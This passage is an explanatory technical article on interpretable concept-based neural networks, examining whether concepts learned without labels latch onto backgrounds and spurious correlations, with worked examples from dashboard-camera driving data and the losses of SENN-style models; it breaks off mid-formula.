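# Why concepts learned without labels follow the background instead of the objects that matter

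## Background, spurious correlation and learned concepts

Concept-based models are neural networks that compute a short list of intermediate quantities, called concepts, and use them to make a prediction. Each concept should stand for something a person could name, such as "red light" or "pedestrian ahead", so that people can see what a prediction is based on. Some of these models learn concepts that people have labelled in advance. Others learn their own concepts during training, which may not be the ones a person would have chosen.

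Suppose a network receives a picture from a dashboard camera and outputs a driving action: forward, stop, left or right. The car is approaching a junction with a red light, and the network correctly outputs "stop". To find out why, an engineer identifies a learned concept that was strongly active and looks at other pictures that activate it. They show junctions with wide asphalt, zebra stripes, poles and a row of shops on the far side. The light is red in some and green in others. The concept responds to the junction's appearance regardless of the light's color. The network still scores well as long as most junctions in the training pictures were labeled "stop", but it fails when the car reaches a junction with a green light, or a red light on a plain stretch of road.

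This simplified example is based on one in Sinha and Zhang (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. They infer from it that, in general, learning concepts without labels makes spurious correlation worse. To judge that claim, we need to distinguish a few terms that are easily confused.

### Concepts, with and without labels

Sinha and Zhang define concepts as abstract entities that people can understand, that many data samples share, and that bear directly on the task. A concept therefore has to mean the same thing from one picture to the next, unlike a saliency map, which is a heat map of the regions in a single picture that most affect some part of the network. But inside the network, a concept is only a unit or a direction that yields one or a few numbers for each picture, and these numbers are not guaranteed to track what the concept's name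 suggests.

In supervised concept learning, people name the concepts before training. In the standard design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), the prediction must pass through a narrow layer of concepts, and training penalises errors on both the concepts and the task. Sinha and Zhang illustrate it with a network that grades knee X-rays using features doctors already look for, such as the joint space and bony growths on the femur. People must label each of these features in every training image, which is expensive.

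Unsupervised concept learning uses no concept labels. In most of machine learning "unsupervised" means no labels at all, but these networks usually still have task labels. The driving network gets the label "stop" on thousands of pictures but never a label for a traffic light. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* that a system taught only that the car should slow down has to work out by itself that the red light was the cause. They introduced BDD-OIA, a dashboard-camera dataset with four driving actions and 21 explanations for them, and gave the network the explanations as extra labels. When a network learns concepts without such labels, a person has to look at the finished concepts and decide what, if anything, to call them.

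### Spurious correlation, dataset bias and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data even though the feature does not make the label correct, so the link can break in new data. In the story above, junctions occur with the label "stop", but a junction is not in itself a reason to stop.

Dataset bias is a property of a collection of pictures, and it exists before anyone trains a network on them. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) measured what appears alongside each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. About 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% show the animal under water. The resulting link between sand and the label "sea turtle" is a spurious correlation.

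Such a link becomes a shortcut only when a trained network relies on it, and a network trained on a biased dataset may not. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) write in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* that a network that relies on a shortcut usually scores well on pictures like those it trained on, then fails systematically when the correlation changes. For backgrounds, this change is called a background shift, meaning that the backgrounds that appear with each label differ between training and use. Vitry and colleagues also point out that test accuracy won't reveal the shortcut if the test pictures have the same bias as the training pictures.

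### Why "background" does not mean "spurious"

A decisive object is the thing in the picture that settles the correct answer, such as a red traffic light for "stop". Background is everything else in the picture, including road, sky, buildings and the general type of scene. A feature can be legitimate even if it is in the background, or spurious even if it looks like an object.

Choi and Lim partly separate background from bias. For each class, they distinguish target concepts, which are needed for recognition (the turtle's shell and head), from context concepts, which appear alongside the class but are not needed to recognize it (beach, open water). A bias concept is a context concept that appears disproportionately often. Open water is therefore background for a turtle but not a bias, while the beach is both. The scheme assumes that context never determines the right answer. This works for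 turtles because a turtle's identity does not depend on its surroundings, but it does not work for driving actions, because whether to go forward depends partly on the scene itself.

The table sorts four worked examples from driving. It lists scenery and separate objects in different rows, although an object that doesn't affect the driving decision, such as a parked car, is strictly also part of the background.

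| | Makes the label correct | Only goes with the label in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenery** | A clear road, for "forward" | The look of a large junction, for "stop" |
| **Separate object** | A red light facing the car, for "stop" | A queue of stopped cars in the next lane, for "stop" |

Clear roads make heat maps hard to interpret. In BDD-OIA, annotators gave "road is clear" as a reason for moving forward 4,838 times. Xu and colleagues broaden the term "object" to include an open lane, but a network that detects an open lane still has to respond to a large patch of empty asphalt. A concept that activates over the whole road is therefore not necessarily a fault. It may be exactly what a careful driver looks at before moving forward, though it would be suspicious as a reason to stop.

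The queue of cars is a hypothetical case, and which column of the table it belongs in depends on its lane. Cars queue at red lights, so a concept that responds to rear bumpers and brake lights would predict "stop" rather well. If the queue is in the car's own lane, it is also a valid reason to stop, and BDD-OIA has an explanation label for it ("Obstacle: car"). If the queue is in the next lane, waiting for a separate turn signal, it is not a reason to stop. And when a car arrives first at a red light, there is no queue for the concept to detect.

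Object cues of this kind are common outside driving. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o's errors on ordinary picture questions and kept those that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, and retained the case only if the accuracy of at least one of three models differed by 30 points or more between the two sets. In one example, the model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In another, an open umbrella leads the model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visible.

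The collection contains 124 such correlations. Objects that commonly appear together account for 33.1% of them, and a single object that dominates the picture accounts for another 37.1%. Misleading background context and three other categories make up the remaining 30% or so. The exact shares should not carry much weight, because the models tested are now old and the collection started from the errors of only one of them. Still, a method that removed all the scenery from a picture would not remove objects such as the ski poles and the umbrella.

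### From Waterbirds to current vision models

The classic experiment on backgrounds is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built around 2019. They pasted pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on to photographs of water or land, and the network has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes the four resulting groups: landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, which dominate the training set, and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which are rare. A network can therefore do well in training by telling water from land and making little use of the bird. Yang and colleagues summarise the typical error as labelling a landbird a waterbird because there is water behind it.

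Average accuracy hides this error, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on how vision networks locate objects, reports both for a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, after ordinary training. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%.

The same table includes a much newer network, the largest version of DINOv2, which learned its image features from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. It reached 98.0% accuracy on average and 94.9% in the worst group. However, it received only the central crop of each picture, where the birds in Waterbirds tend to be. A small version of DINOv2 had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with central crops and 32.4% with random ones. Because cropping can remove much of the difficulty, the benchmark is no longer a good guide to whether the problem persists.

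A better guide comes from Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, who tested 35 vision models on a graded version of the same idea. They took ImageNet photographs, removed the main object from each, filled in the hole, and checked the results by eye, which left 1,137 empty scenes. Then they pasted in other objects, from ones closely related to whatever had been there before to ones with no relation to it. To measure how related two classes are, they used the final layer of trained classifiers, which holds one list of weights for each class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the weights for classes $i$ and $j$, the distance is

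$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}.$$

This distance is close to zero when the two lists point the same way, as for two similar birds, and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them so that the measure would not depend on any single classifier.

In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the object and the scene grew less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched to the worst-matched pairs. The decline remained after controlling for the object's position and size, and for which object and background were used. Given only the scenes with the objects removed, six representative models still predicted the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

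Accuracy was only about 12 to 16 points lower with the object alone on a plain or noisy backdrop than in the original photographs, so the models rely mostly on the object, with some help from the scene. On some backgrounds, mostly human environments rather than nature scenes, the models recognised unrelated objects more easily than related ones. The pictures are also composites, and Bersch and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of an object not belonging in a scene from the effect of it looking wrong where they pasted it.

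Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that lower accuracy in unusual scenes does not prove that the background caused the errors, because unusual pictures often differ in pose, scale and viewpoint too. They studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by blocking groups of similar image patches one at a time and recording how far the match score fell. They then compared the influential regions with the outline of the object. On ImageNet, they attributed 9.1% of CLIP's errors to the background and 46.6% to confusion between classes that look alike.

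That is a fair warning about benchmarks that rely on accuracy alone, but the 9.1% counts only errors, so it does not measure how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. It leaves out correct answers that rely on the background, as in one of their own examples, where CLIP recognizes a water ouzel because of the water around it. Such answers can become errors when the background changes. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes into new scenes, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

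Large models that answer questions about pictures have a related weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept a set of pictures fixed and changed the object they asked about so that it clashed with the scene. The F1 score of GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, fell from 100 to about 61 (F1 combines misses and false alarms). That test had only 50 questions, and the new objects may have been harder to see for other reasons. On their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

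These results suggest that recent vision models still depend on the background, though less than the old Waterbirds figures imply. None of the experiments used a network that had to predict through concepts it had learned itself, so background dependence can arise without concept learning.

### The two parts of the survey's claim

Sinha and Zhang claim that concepts learned without supervision follow dataset bias, so if a label is correlated with a background in the training pictures, some of the concepts will be about the background. They also claim that unsupervised concept learning will "amplify common problems encountered with standard model training", including spurious correlation. Their reason is that concepts without labels can become anything that improves performance on the task, whereas human labels constrain supervised concepts.

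One can test the first assertion, about what concepts respond to, by looking at the concepts of a single network. Vitry and colleagues did something close to this when they trained an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds and then split its internal activity into additive parts, without concept labels. They counted a part as a background concept if background made up at least 85% of the pixels in the image patches that activated it most, and they reliably found at least one. In a simpler experiment, where the colour of a handwritten digit played the role of the background, networks trained on unbiased data produced no such concept.

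That supports the first assertion but doesn't address the second. The Waterbirds network was an ordinary classifier that had learned to rely on the background before anyone searched it for concepts. A background concept found this way may only reveal that existing dependence, which would make it a useful warning but not evidence of added harm.

Showing amplification requires comparing a network that learns concepts with an ordinary network, both trained on the same biased pictures and tested after the same background shift. If the concept network loses more accuracy, or depends more on the background by some other agreed measure, the second assertion has support. The heat maps in the driving example cannot provide this comparison on their own. Whether the example supports even the first assertion depends on interpretation, because Sawada and Nakamura (2022), who ran the experiment in *C-SENN*,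 described the earlier model's concepts as hard to interpret, while Sinha and Zhang described background features as dominating.

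## How a network learns concepts without concept labels

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, a formula that gives worse outputs a higher score. Sinha and Zhang say that concepts learned without labels can become anything useful for the task, but whether this is true depends on what the loss contains. They give as the founding example the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The driving model whose concepts followed the scene is a modified SENN.

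### From a linear formula to learned concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People can understand such a model because each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the effects don't interact. But a linear formula over pixels would work very poorly for driving, so they make the model more flexible in two steps.

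In the first step, the coefficients stop being fixed. A neural network, $\theta$, computes a new set of them for every picture. Without further restrictions, the result is about as flexible as any deep network and just as hard to read. In the second step, concepts replace the pixels. Another network, the encoder $c$, turns the picture $x$ into a short list of $k$ numbers, and the prediction is

$$f(x)=\theta(x)^\top c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,c_i(x).$$

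The value $c_i(x)$ is supposed to give the degree to which concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is supposed to give how much that concept counts toward the prediction for this picture. If there are several possible outputs, each concept has one weight per output. The explanation is the list of these values and weights, which the network has to compute anyway to make its prediction.

Take the dashboard picture of a junction with a red light. Suppose a SENN has only three concepts, and someone who has looked at the pictures that activate them most has named them "junction look", "open road" and "poles and signs". With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

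| Concept | Value | Weight for "stop" | Adds to "stop" | Weight for "forward" | Adds to "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction look | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −1.0 | −0.90 |
| Open road | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Poles and signs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| **Total** | | | **1.85** | | **−0.57** |

A picture in BDD-OIA can have more than one correct action, so the network converts each total into a probability separately. Here it gives 86% for "stop" and 36% for "forward". It correctly outputs "stop", but its explanation is that the picture looks like a junction, and none of the three concepts stands for the light.

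The traffic light could still affect the prediction through the weights, because $\theta$ also receives the whole picture. $\theta$ could give "junction look" a weight of 2.0 for "stop" when the light is red and 0.2 when it is green. The prediction would then depend on the light even though no concept represents it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely mainly on $\theta$ for the model's flexibility. In their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, $\theta$ has five convolutional layers and the encoder has two. So if a concept's heat map doesn't highlight the traffic light, that is evidence that the concept doesn't depend on the light, but weaker evidence that the prediction doesn't.

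### The three losses

The loss adds up three terms, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting how much the second and third count:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_x\big(x,g(c(x))\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_\theta.$$

The task loss $\mathcal{L}_y$ compares the predicted actions with the correct ones, $y$. If the correct answer for the junction picture is "stop" only, the 36% for "forward" is too high and the 86% for "stop" could be higher. Training passes this error back to each concept in proportion to its weights:

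$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial c_i}=\sum_a (p_a-y_a)\,\theta_{ia},$$

where $p_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $y_a$ is 1 if the action is correct and 0 if it isn't. With the numbers in the table, the next step makes "junction look" respond more strongly to this picture and "open road" less strongly. Both changes improve the answer, and neither involves the light.

Another network, the decoder $g$, redraws the picture from the concept values alone, and the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_x$ is the difference between the original and the copy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include this loss so that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the picture.

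The stability loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is there to make the weights behave like the coefficients of a linear formula. If the weights really were constant, then changing the picture slightly could change the prediction only by changing the concepts. By the chain rule, the gradient of the prediction would be $\theta(x)^\top J_x^c$, where the Jacobian $J_x^c$ lists how fast each concept changes with each input value. The loss measures how far the actual gradient is from this:

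$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^\top J_x^c\big\|.$$

For a single output, the product rule gives the actual gradient as $\theta(x)^\top J_x^c+c(x)^\top J_x^\theta$, so the loss equals $\|c(x)^\top J_x^\theta\|$, the size of the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. The loss is small when the weights hardly change when the picture changes slightly.

The penalty discourages the network from sending information about the light through the weights, but does not prevent it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the penalty local because they thought a single limit for all possible pictures was too strict. The weights can therefore be steady around every red-light picture and every green-light picture, but still differ between the two groups.

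They also use a sparsity penalty, so that a few concepts are enough to describe each picture. To give each concept a meaning, they pick the few training pictures with the highest value for it, called its prototypes, and leave people to work out what those pictures have in common. They list "an immediate human-understandable interpretation" among the things a concept should have, but the prototypes are chosen after training and don't affect what the network learns.

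On handwritten digits this worked fairly well. One concept seemed to stand for the diagonal stroke of a 7, and accuracy was 98.7% with the strongest stability penalty tested, against 99.1% with none. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 78.6%, the concepts mostly followed dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. In one example, the network mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors were, but the first SENN paper already contained a case of a learned concept following the background.

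### Changes for large pictures

The original SENN could not run on dashboard pictures. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) give two reasons. A decoder that redraws a large picture needs a great many parameters, and the stability loss needs a Jacobian with an entry for every pair of concept and input value. Their modified version, M-SENN, avoids both problems by working mostly with features, the intermediate numbers that an existing vision network computes from a picture.

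For BDD-OIA, the features come from Faster R-CNN, an object detector already trained on labelled objects in other datasets, including one of driving scenes. The concepts therefore depend indirectly on object labels, although nobody labelled the concepts themselves. Sawada and Nakamura kept the detector frozen while the model learned the concepts. They used its features for the whole picture and left out those for each detected object. The encoder and the weight network both start from the resulting list of 2,048 numbers, $h(x)$.

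In place of the decoder, M-SENN has a discriminator $d$, a small network that receives a list of concept values and a list of features and has to determine whether they come from the same picture. Its output should be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}=\big(d(c(x),h(x))-1\big)^2+\big(d(c(x),h(x'))-0\big)^2.$$

Here $x$ might be the junction and $x'$ a stretch of motorway. Training adjusts both the encoder and the discriminator to reduce this loss, so the concepts come to carry information that helps match them with the right picture. Any difference between the pictures can help, whether in the buildings, the weather or the traffic lights.

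The stability loss now uses $h$ instead of $x$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_h f(x)-\theta(x)^\top J_h^c\big\|.$$

By the chain rule, the original expression inside the norm equals the new one multiplied by $J_x^h$, the Jacobian of the features, so if the new loss is zero, the original must be zero too. A BDD-OIA picture has about 2.8 million input values, so for 30 concepts the Jacobian shrinks from about 83 million entries to about 61,000. However, a small change in the picture could still cause a large change in the features, and with them the weights.

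The last change replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed rule called k-winners-take-all. For each picture, the $k$ concepts with the highest values keep their values and the rest become zero. Sawada and Nakamura set $k$ to 7 for BDD-OIA. If a concept for traffic lights ranks eighth in the junction picture, it contributes nothing to that prediction, however important the light is. The task loss on that picture doesn't correct the omission.

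### What human concept labels add

A CBM has a different kind of loss, because it also learns from human concept labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe three ways to train one. They can train the concepts and the final predictor independently, giving the predictor the human labels during training. They can train the concepts first and the predictor afterwards, on the concept values that the network outputs. Or they can train both at once, with the joint loss

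$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBM}}=\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_j\big(c_j(x),c_j\big),$$

where $c_j$ is the human label for concept $j$ and $c_j(x)$ is the network's value for it. There is one term for each of the human concepts, 21 of them in BDD-OIA. If the label says that the light is red and the corresponding unit outputs 0.1, the loss goes up even if the network has correctly output "stop". As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this pressure disappears and the model becomes an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer.

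The next table compares the CBM's concept term with every term in SENN and M-SENN. The last column covers a concept that responds to how a junction looks, regardless of the light.

| Term or rule | What it uses | Effect of a "junction look" concept |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Predicted and correct actions | Lowers it if most junctions have the label "stop" |
| Reconstruction loss (SENN) | The picture and its redrawn copy | Lowers it by helping to redraw the scene |
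| Discriminator loss (M-SENN) | Concept values, and features from the same or another picture | Lowers it by distinguishing junctions from other scenes |
| Stability loss | Rates of change of the prediction and the concepts, and the weights | Compatible with a low loss if its weight stays steady |
| Sparsity penalty or k-strongest rule | The size of the concept values | Compatible with either if few other concepts are active |
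| Concept term (CBM only) | Concept values and human labels | Raises it if the unit's label is "red light" and the light is green |

Nothing in the SENN or M-SENN rows refers to an object, a region of the picture or a human meaning. The task loss comes closest, because the color of the light helped decide the label "stop". But very different sets of concepts may predict that label equally well. C-SENN, a later model by Sawada and Nakamura, brings regions into training through object masks and contrastive losses.

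Two experiments outside driving suggest that this gap has practical consequences. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN to grade knee X-rays, then used a linear formula to try to predict the features doctors look for from the network's internal activity. The typical error was 0.676, almost the same as the 0.680 they got from an ordinary network, while the CBMs' own concept predictions had errors of 0.53 to 0.54. So the SENN's training left it about as far from the doctors' concepts as ordinary training did.

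Sawada and Nakamura found something similar with photographs of 200 bird species. M-SENN misidentified 19.1% of the birds and their CBM 19.9%, but M-SENN's error in predicting human-labelled attributes such as wing colour was higher, at 0.053 against 0.031. The comparison of species accuracy is uneven because M-SENN had 256 concepts and the CBM had 112. The researchers also trained a model that combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and gradually replaced the labelled ones with unlabelled ones while keeping the total the same. Species accuracy barely changed, but the concepts matched the human-labelled attributes less and less.

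Even with human labels, however, a unit can learn the wrong thing, because the concept term checks whether the unit's value is right but not which part of the picture it came from. If red lights in the training pictures nearly always hang over large junctions, a "red light" unit can reach a low loss by responding to junctions. The concept term penalises that unit only on pictures that show a junction without a red light, or a red light without a junction. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can score well on concepts through spurious correlations if the validation pictures are skewed. Sinha and Zhang describe a study by Raman and colleagues in which CBMs still gave values for a concept after the researchers had covered the part of the picture that contained it.

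### Concepts from a finished network

SENN and its variants learn their concepts while they learn the task. Two other families of methods look for concepts in the internal activity of a network that is already trained.

The first factorises that activity, which means splitting it into a set of shared parts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) do this in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. They run $N$ pictures through a trained network and put the resulting features in a table $A$, with one row per picture. Then they look for two smaller tables, $U$ and $C$, whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

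$$\min_{U,C}\;\|A-UC\|_F^2.$$

Each row of $C$ is a concept, represented as a direction among the features, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one picture. Schrodi and colleagues allow no negative numbers in either table, so a picture's features must be built by adding concepts, without subtracting any. Other methods, including K-means clustering and principal component analysis, solve the same problem with different restrictions on $U$ and $C$.

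To make predictions from these concepts, they measure how closely a new picture's features align with each concept, keep only the closest matches, and train a linear classifier on those. Their rule for keeping concepts is much like M-SENN's, but the concepts stay fixed. With 3,000 concepts for ImageNet, about 42 of them active per picture, the model was 79.3% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

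The second family uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the features as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any one picture, and then rebuilds the features from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt features and favours lists with few nonzero entries. This is mathematically another version of the factorisation problem, but SAEs have become a separate family because they can supply thousands of candidate concepts, far more than most tasks need.

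Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, propose a way to choose among them. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the features of a frozen network, and build up a short list of SAE concepts that reproduces the teacher's outputs. In each round they find the pictures on which the current list does worst, and within those pictures the patches that influence the teacher but not the current list. The SAE concepts most active in those patches become candidates. If $R$ is the part of the teacher's output that the current list fails to explain, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ contains the values of concept $j$ for all the pictures, the candidate with the highest score

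$$s_j=\frac{\|\mathbf{c}_j^\top R\|}{\|\mathbf{c}_j\|+\epsilon}$$

joins the list ($\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero). For each picture, $\mathbf{c}_j$ holds the concept's highest value in any one patch, so a concept for a small traffic light can register as strongly as one that covers the whole road.

The score measures how well a concept explains the teacher's outputs. If the teacher outputs "stop" at junctions whether the light is red or green, "junction look" scores highly and a concept for the light adds little to the explanation. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the final list, since even a well-named concept can track a spurious correlation. They argue that this is realistic for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

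### Learning concepts and finding them

How concepts affect a network depends on when they are introduced. In a SENN, the task loss shapes the concepts and the weights together, so learning concepts can change what the prediction relies on. In principle, this could make the network depend more or less on the background than an ordinary network would.

Concepts found in a trained network can't change the features they came from. A background concept may reveal a dependence the network already had, as in the Waterbirds classifier that Vitry and colleagues searched. Schrodi and colleagues expect their models to inherit biases from the frozen features, and their tests suggest that they do. Their ImageNet model handled twelve kinds of image distortion about as well as the original network and relied on texture over shape to a similar degree. None of these tests measured reliance on backgrounds,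 but the models probably inherit that too.

The extraction method can also introduce distortions. It may merge two unrelated things into one concept, or leave out a weak response to traffic lights that the network does use, so the list of concepts makes the network look worse than it is. Naming the concepts adds more errors. When Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o name their concepts, it labelled one "motorcycle racing" although the example pictures included a baseball player and a cyclist. They suspect the concept was about safety equipment.

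Their model and AnyBottle fall between the two cases because each trains a new classifier on the concepts it has found. The features stay the same, but the new classifier can weight them differently. In early experiments, Schrodi and colleagues found that their models relied too much on a single concept, so they began switching off concepts at random during training to make the models use more of them. If that single concept had been a background one, the new model could have been more fragile than the network it came from.

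M-SENN is also a mixed case. It learns its concepts along with the task, but it builds them on the features of a frozen object detector. No choice of concepts can restore information about a traffic light that those features leave out. So if M-SENN's concepts miss the lights, the cause could be the features as well as the way it learns concepts.

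## What the driving-camera experiments show

Sinha and Zhang take their driving example from C-SENN, the second of two concept models that Sawada and Nakamura tested on BDD-OIA in 2022. What those tests can show about backgrounds depends on the dataset's pictures and how people labelled them.

### The pictures and labels in BDD-OIA

Xu and colleagues selected the pictures from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashboard-camera videos. Much of driving requires no decision except to keep going, so they kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. That left 22,924 five-second clips, in varied weather and at different times of day. The average picture contains 8.0 pedestrians, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K. The rule makes the driving decisions harder, but it also removes some of the pictures that would best separate a red light from its usual surroundings,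 such as those of a red light on an empty road.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, labelled each clip with the actions open to the driver and chose reasons from a list of 21. The actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left and turning right, with lane changes counted as turns. Several can be correct at once. Xu and colleagues preferred this to recording what the driver did, because a driver who went straight may also have been free to turn. Labels from the cars' motion sensors included only 111 left turns and 94 right turns among 11,236 training pictures.

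The new labels are still uneven, with 12,491 for forward, 10,432 for stop, and roughly 6,000 for each turn. Among the reasons, "Traffic light is green" appears 7,805 times and "No lane on the left" 150 times. A traffic light is the reason for stopping 5,381 times, about half the number of stop labels. That figure may not be exact, because the same table lists riders as obstacles 5,255 times and cars only 233 times, which is hard to believe in such heavy traffic.

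Some labels don't match their pictures. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a picture labelled "traffic light is green" in which no light is visible. Sawada and Nakamura show another in which the labels allow both turns, although the picture doesn't show whether the car can turn. One possible cause is that the workers labelled whole clips, while the networks usually receive only the last frame. Many pictures are also duplicates or have missing labels. Removing them for *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cut the training set from 16,082 pictures to 7,946.

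BDD-OIA has no boxes or outlines around objects either, so anyone measuring how much of a heat map falls on traffic lights has to mark the lights first.

The usual score on BDD-OIA is F1, calculated for each action and averaged over the four. If precision $P$ is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of correct actions that it finds, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

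A rule that answered "yes" to every action in every picture would have perfect recall, and its precision for each action would be the share of pictures with that action. From Xu and colleagues' counts, its F1 score would be about 0.71 for forward, 0.63 for stop, 0.41 for left and 0.44 for right, an average of 0.55. The results that follow can be compared with these scores, but a network that separates the pictures better than this rule can still score lower if it answers "yes" too rarely.

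### Whole scenes and detected objects

Before anyone trained a concept model on these pictures, Xu and colleagues compared two sources of information in their own network, both from the object detector Faster R-CNN. One branch summarises the features of the whole picture, and another takes the features of each detected object separately. A selector then picks the ten objects that seem most relevant to the driving decision.

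| Features used | F1 for "stop" | Average F1 for the four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects only | 0.649 | 0.574 |
| Whole scene only | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| Whole scene and ten random objects | 0.778 | 0.685 |
| Whole scene and ten selected objects | 0.781 | 0.718 |

The whole scene alone did much better than the objects alone, and adding selected objects to it hardly improved predictions of "stop". The whole scene includes the traffic lights, so these results don't establish that the network decides when to stop from the background. Xu and colleagues show that, after training, the features of the scene branch are strongest around the objects that matter for the decision. They attribute the poor result for objects alone to the loss of spatial information. A red light is a reason to stop only if it faces the car's own lane, and a cropped picture of the light doesn't show which lane it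 faces.

So the comparison is more informative about position than about background. It is still relevant to the concept models, because M-SENN and C-SENN use only features of the whole picture. They have no separate list of objects to use if a small light barely affects those features.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to add the 21 reasons as training labels. With action labels alone, their full network had an average F1 of 0.632, and adding the reasons raised it to 0.718. The improvement was largest for left turns, from 0.419 to 0.630, and smaller for "stop", from 0.758 to 0.781. The network therefore predicted "stop" almost as well without labels for red lights. Either it learned the role of the lights from the action labels, or other things in the pictures were nearly as good a guide.

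### Unlabelled concepts next to labelled ones

In their first paper, Sawada and Nakamura combined labelled and unlabelled concepts in one model, CBM-AUC ("concept bottleneck model with additional unsupervised concepts"). They reasoned that a concept layer with only 21 units is too small to hold everything a driver knows, some of which people can't easily put into words. For BDD-OIA they used 30 units, nine of them without labels. They trained the labelled units with a concept loss, as in an ordinary CBM, and the unlabelled ones as in M-SENN.

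| Model | Average action F1 | F1 for "stop" | Average F1 for the 21 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 0.732 | 0.292 |
| M-SENN | 0.539 | 0.727 | 0.098 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.658 | 0.751 | 0.342 |

The last column measures how well each model recovers the human reasons. M-SENN's score of 0.098 is the closest either paper comes to measuring whether unlabelled concepts miss the objects that matter. But the score is an average over all 21 reasons, including very rare ones, and there is no separate figure for traffic lights. A low score also doesn't show what the units respond to instead, which could be the background or mixtures of cars, lights and signs that match no single label.

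Sawada and Nakamura's own examples suggest that unlabelled concepts can mix several kinds of object. They used Grad-CAM to make heat maps for two of CBM-AUC's unlabelled concepts, and one map highlights traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. They call such concepts "entangled" and would have preferred a separate concept for each kind of object. This concept is hard to name, but it responded to objects that should decide whether a car stops. It is only one example, and the labelled units in the same model may have affected what it learned, but it doesn't fit a general rule that unlabelled concepts follow the background.

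In another experiment, they replaced Faster R-CNN with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and kept the rest of the method the same. Average action F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.485, and concept F1 fell from 0.342 to 0.16. The heat maps for labelled concepts such as "Traffic light is green" and "Obstacle: person" no longer matched their names. Both versions had human concept labels, so the features a concept model starts from can strongly affect whether its concepts fall on the right objects.

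### How C-SENN learns its concepts

Sawada and Nakamura designed C-SENN because M-SENN's concepts were hard to interpret in complex street scenes. They thought the true-or-false judgements of M-SENN's discriminator made it difficult to give similar pictures similar concepts. C-SENN replaces the discriminator with two contrastive losses, which compare the concept values of different pictures or of different versions of the same picture.

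The supervised contrastive loss uses the action labels. For picture $i$, with its list of concept values $c_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}}(i)=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(c_i^\top c_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(c_i^\top c_a/\tau)}.$$

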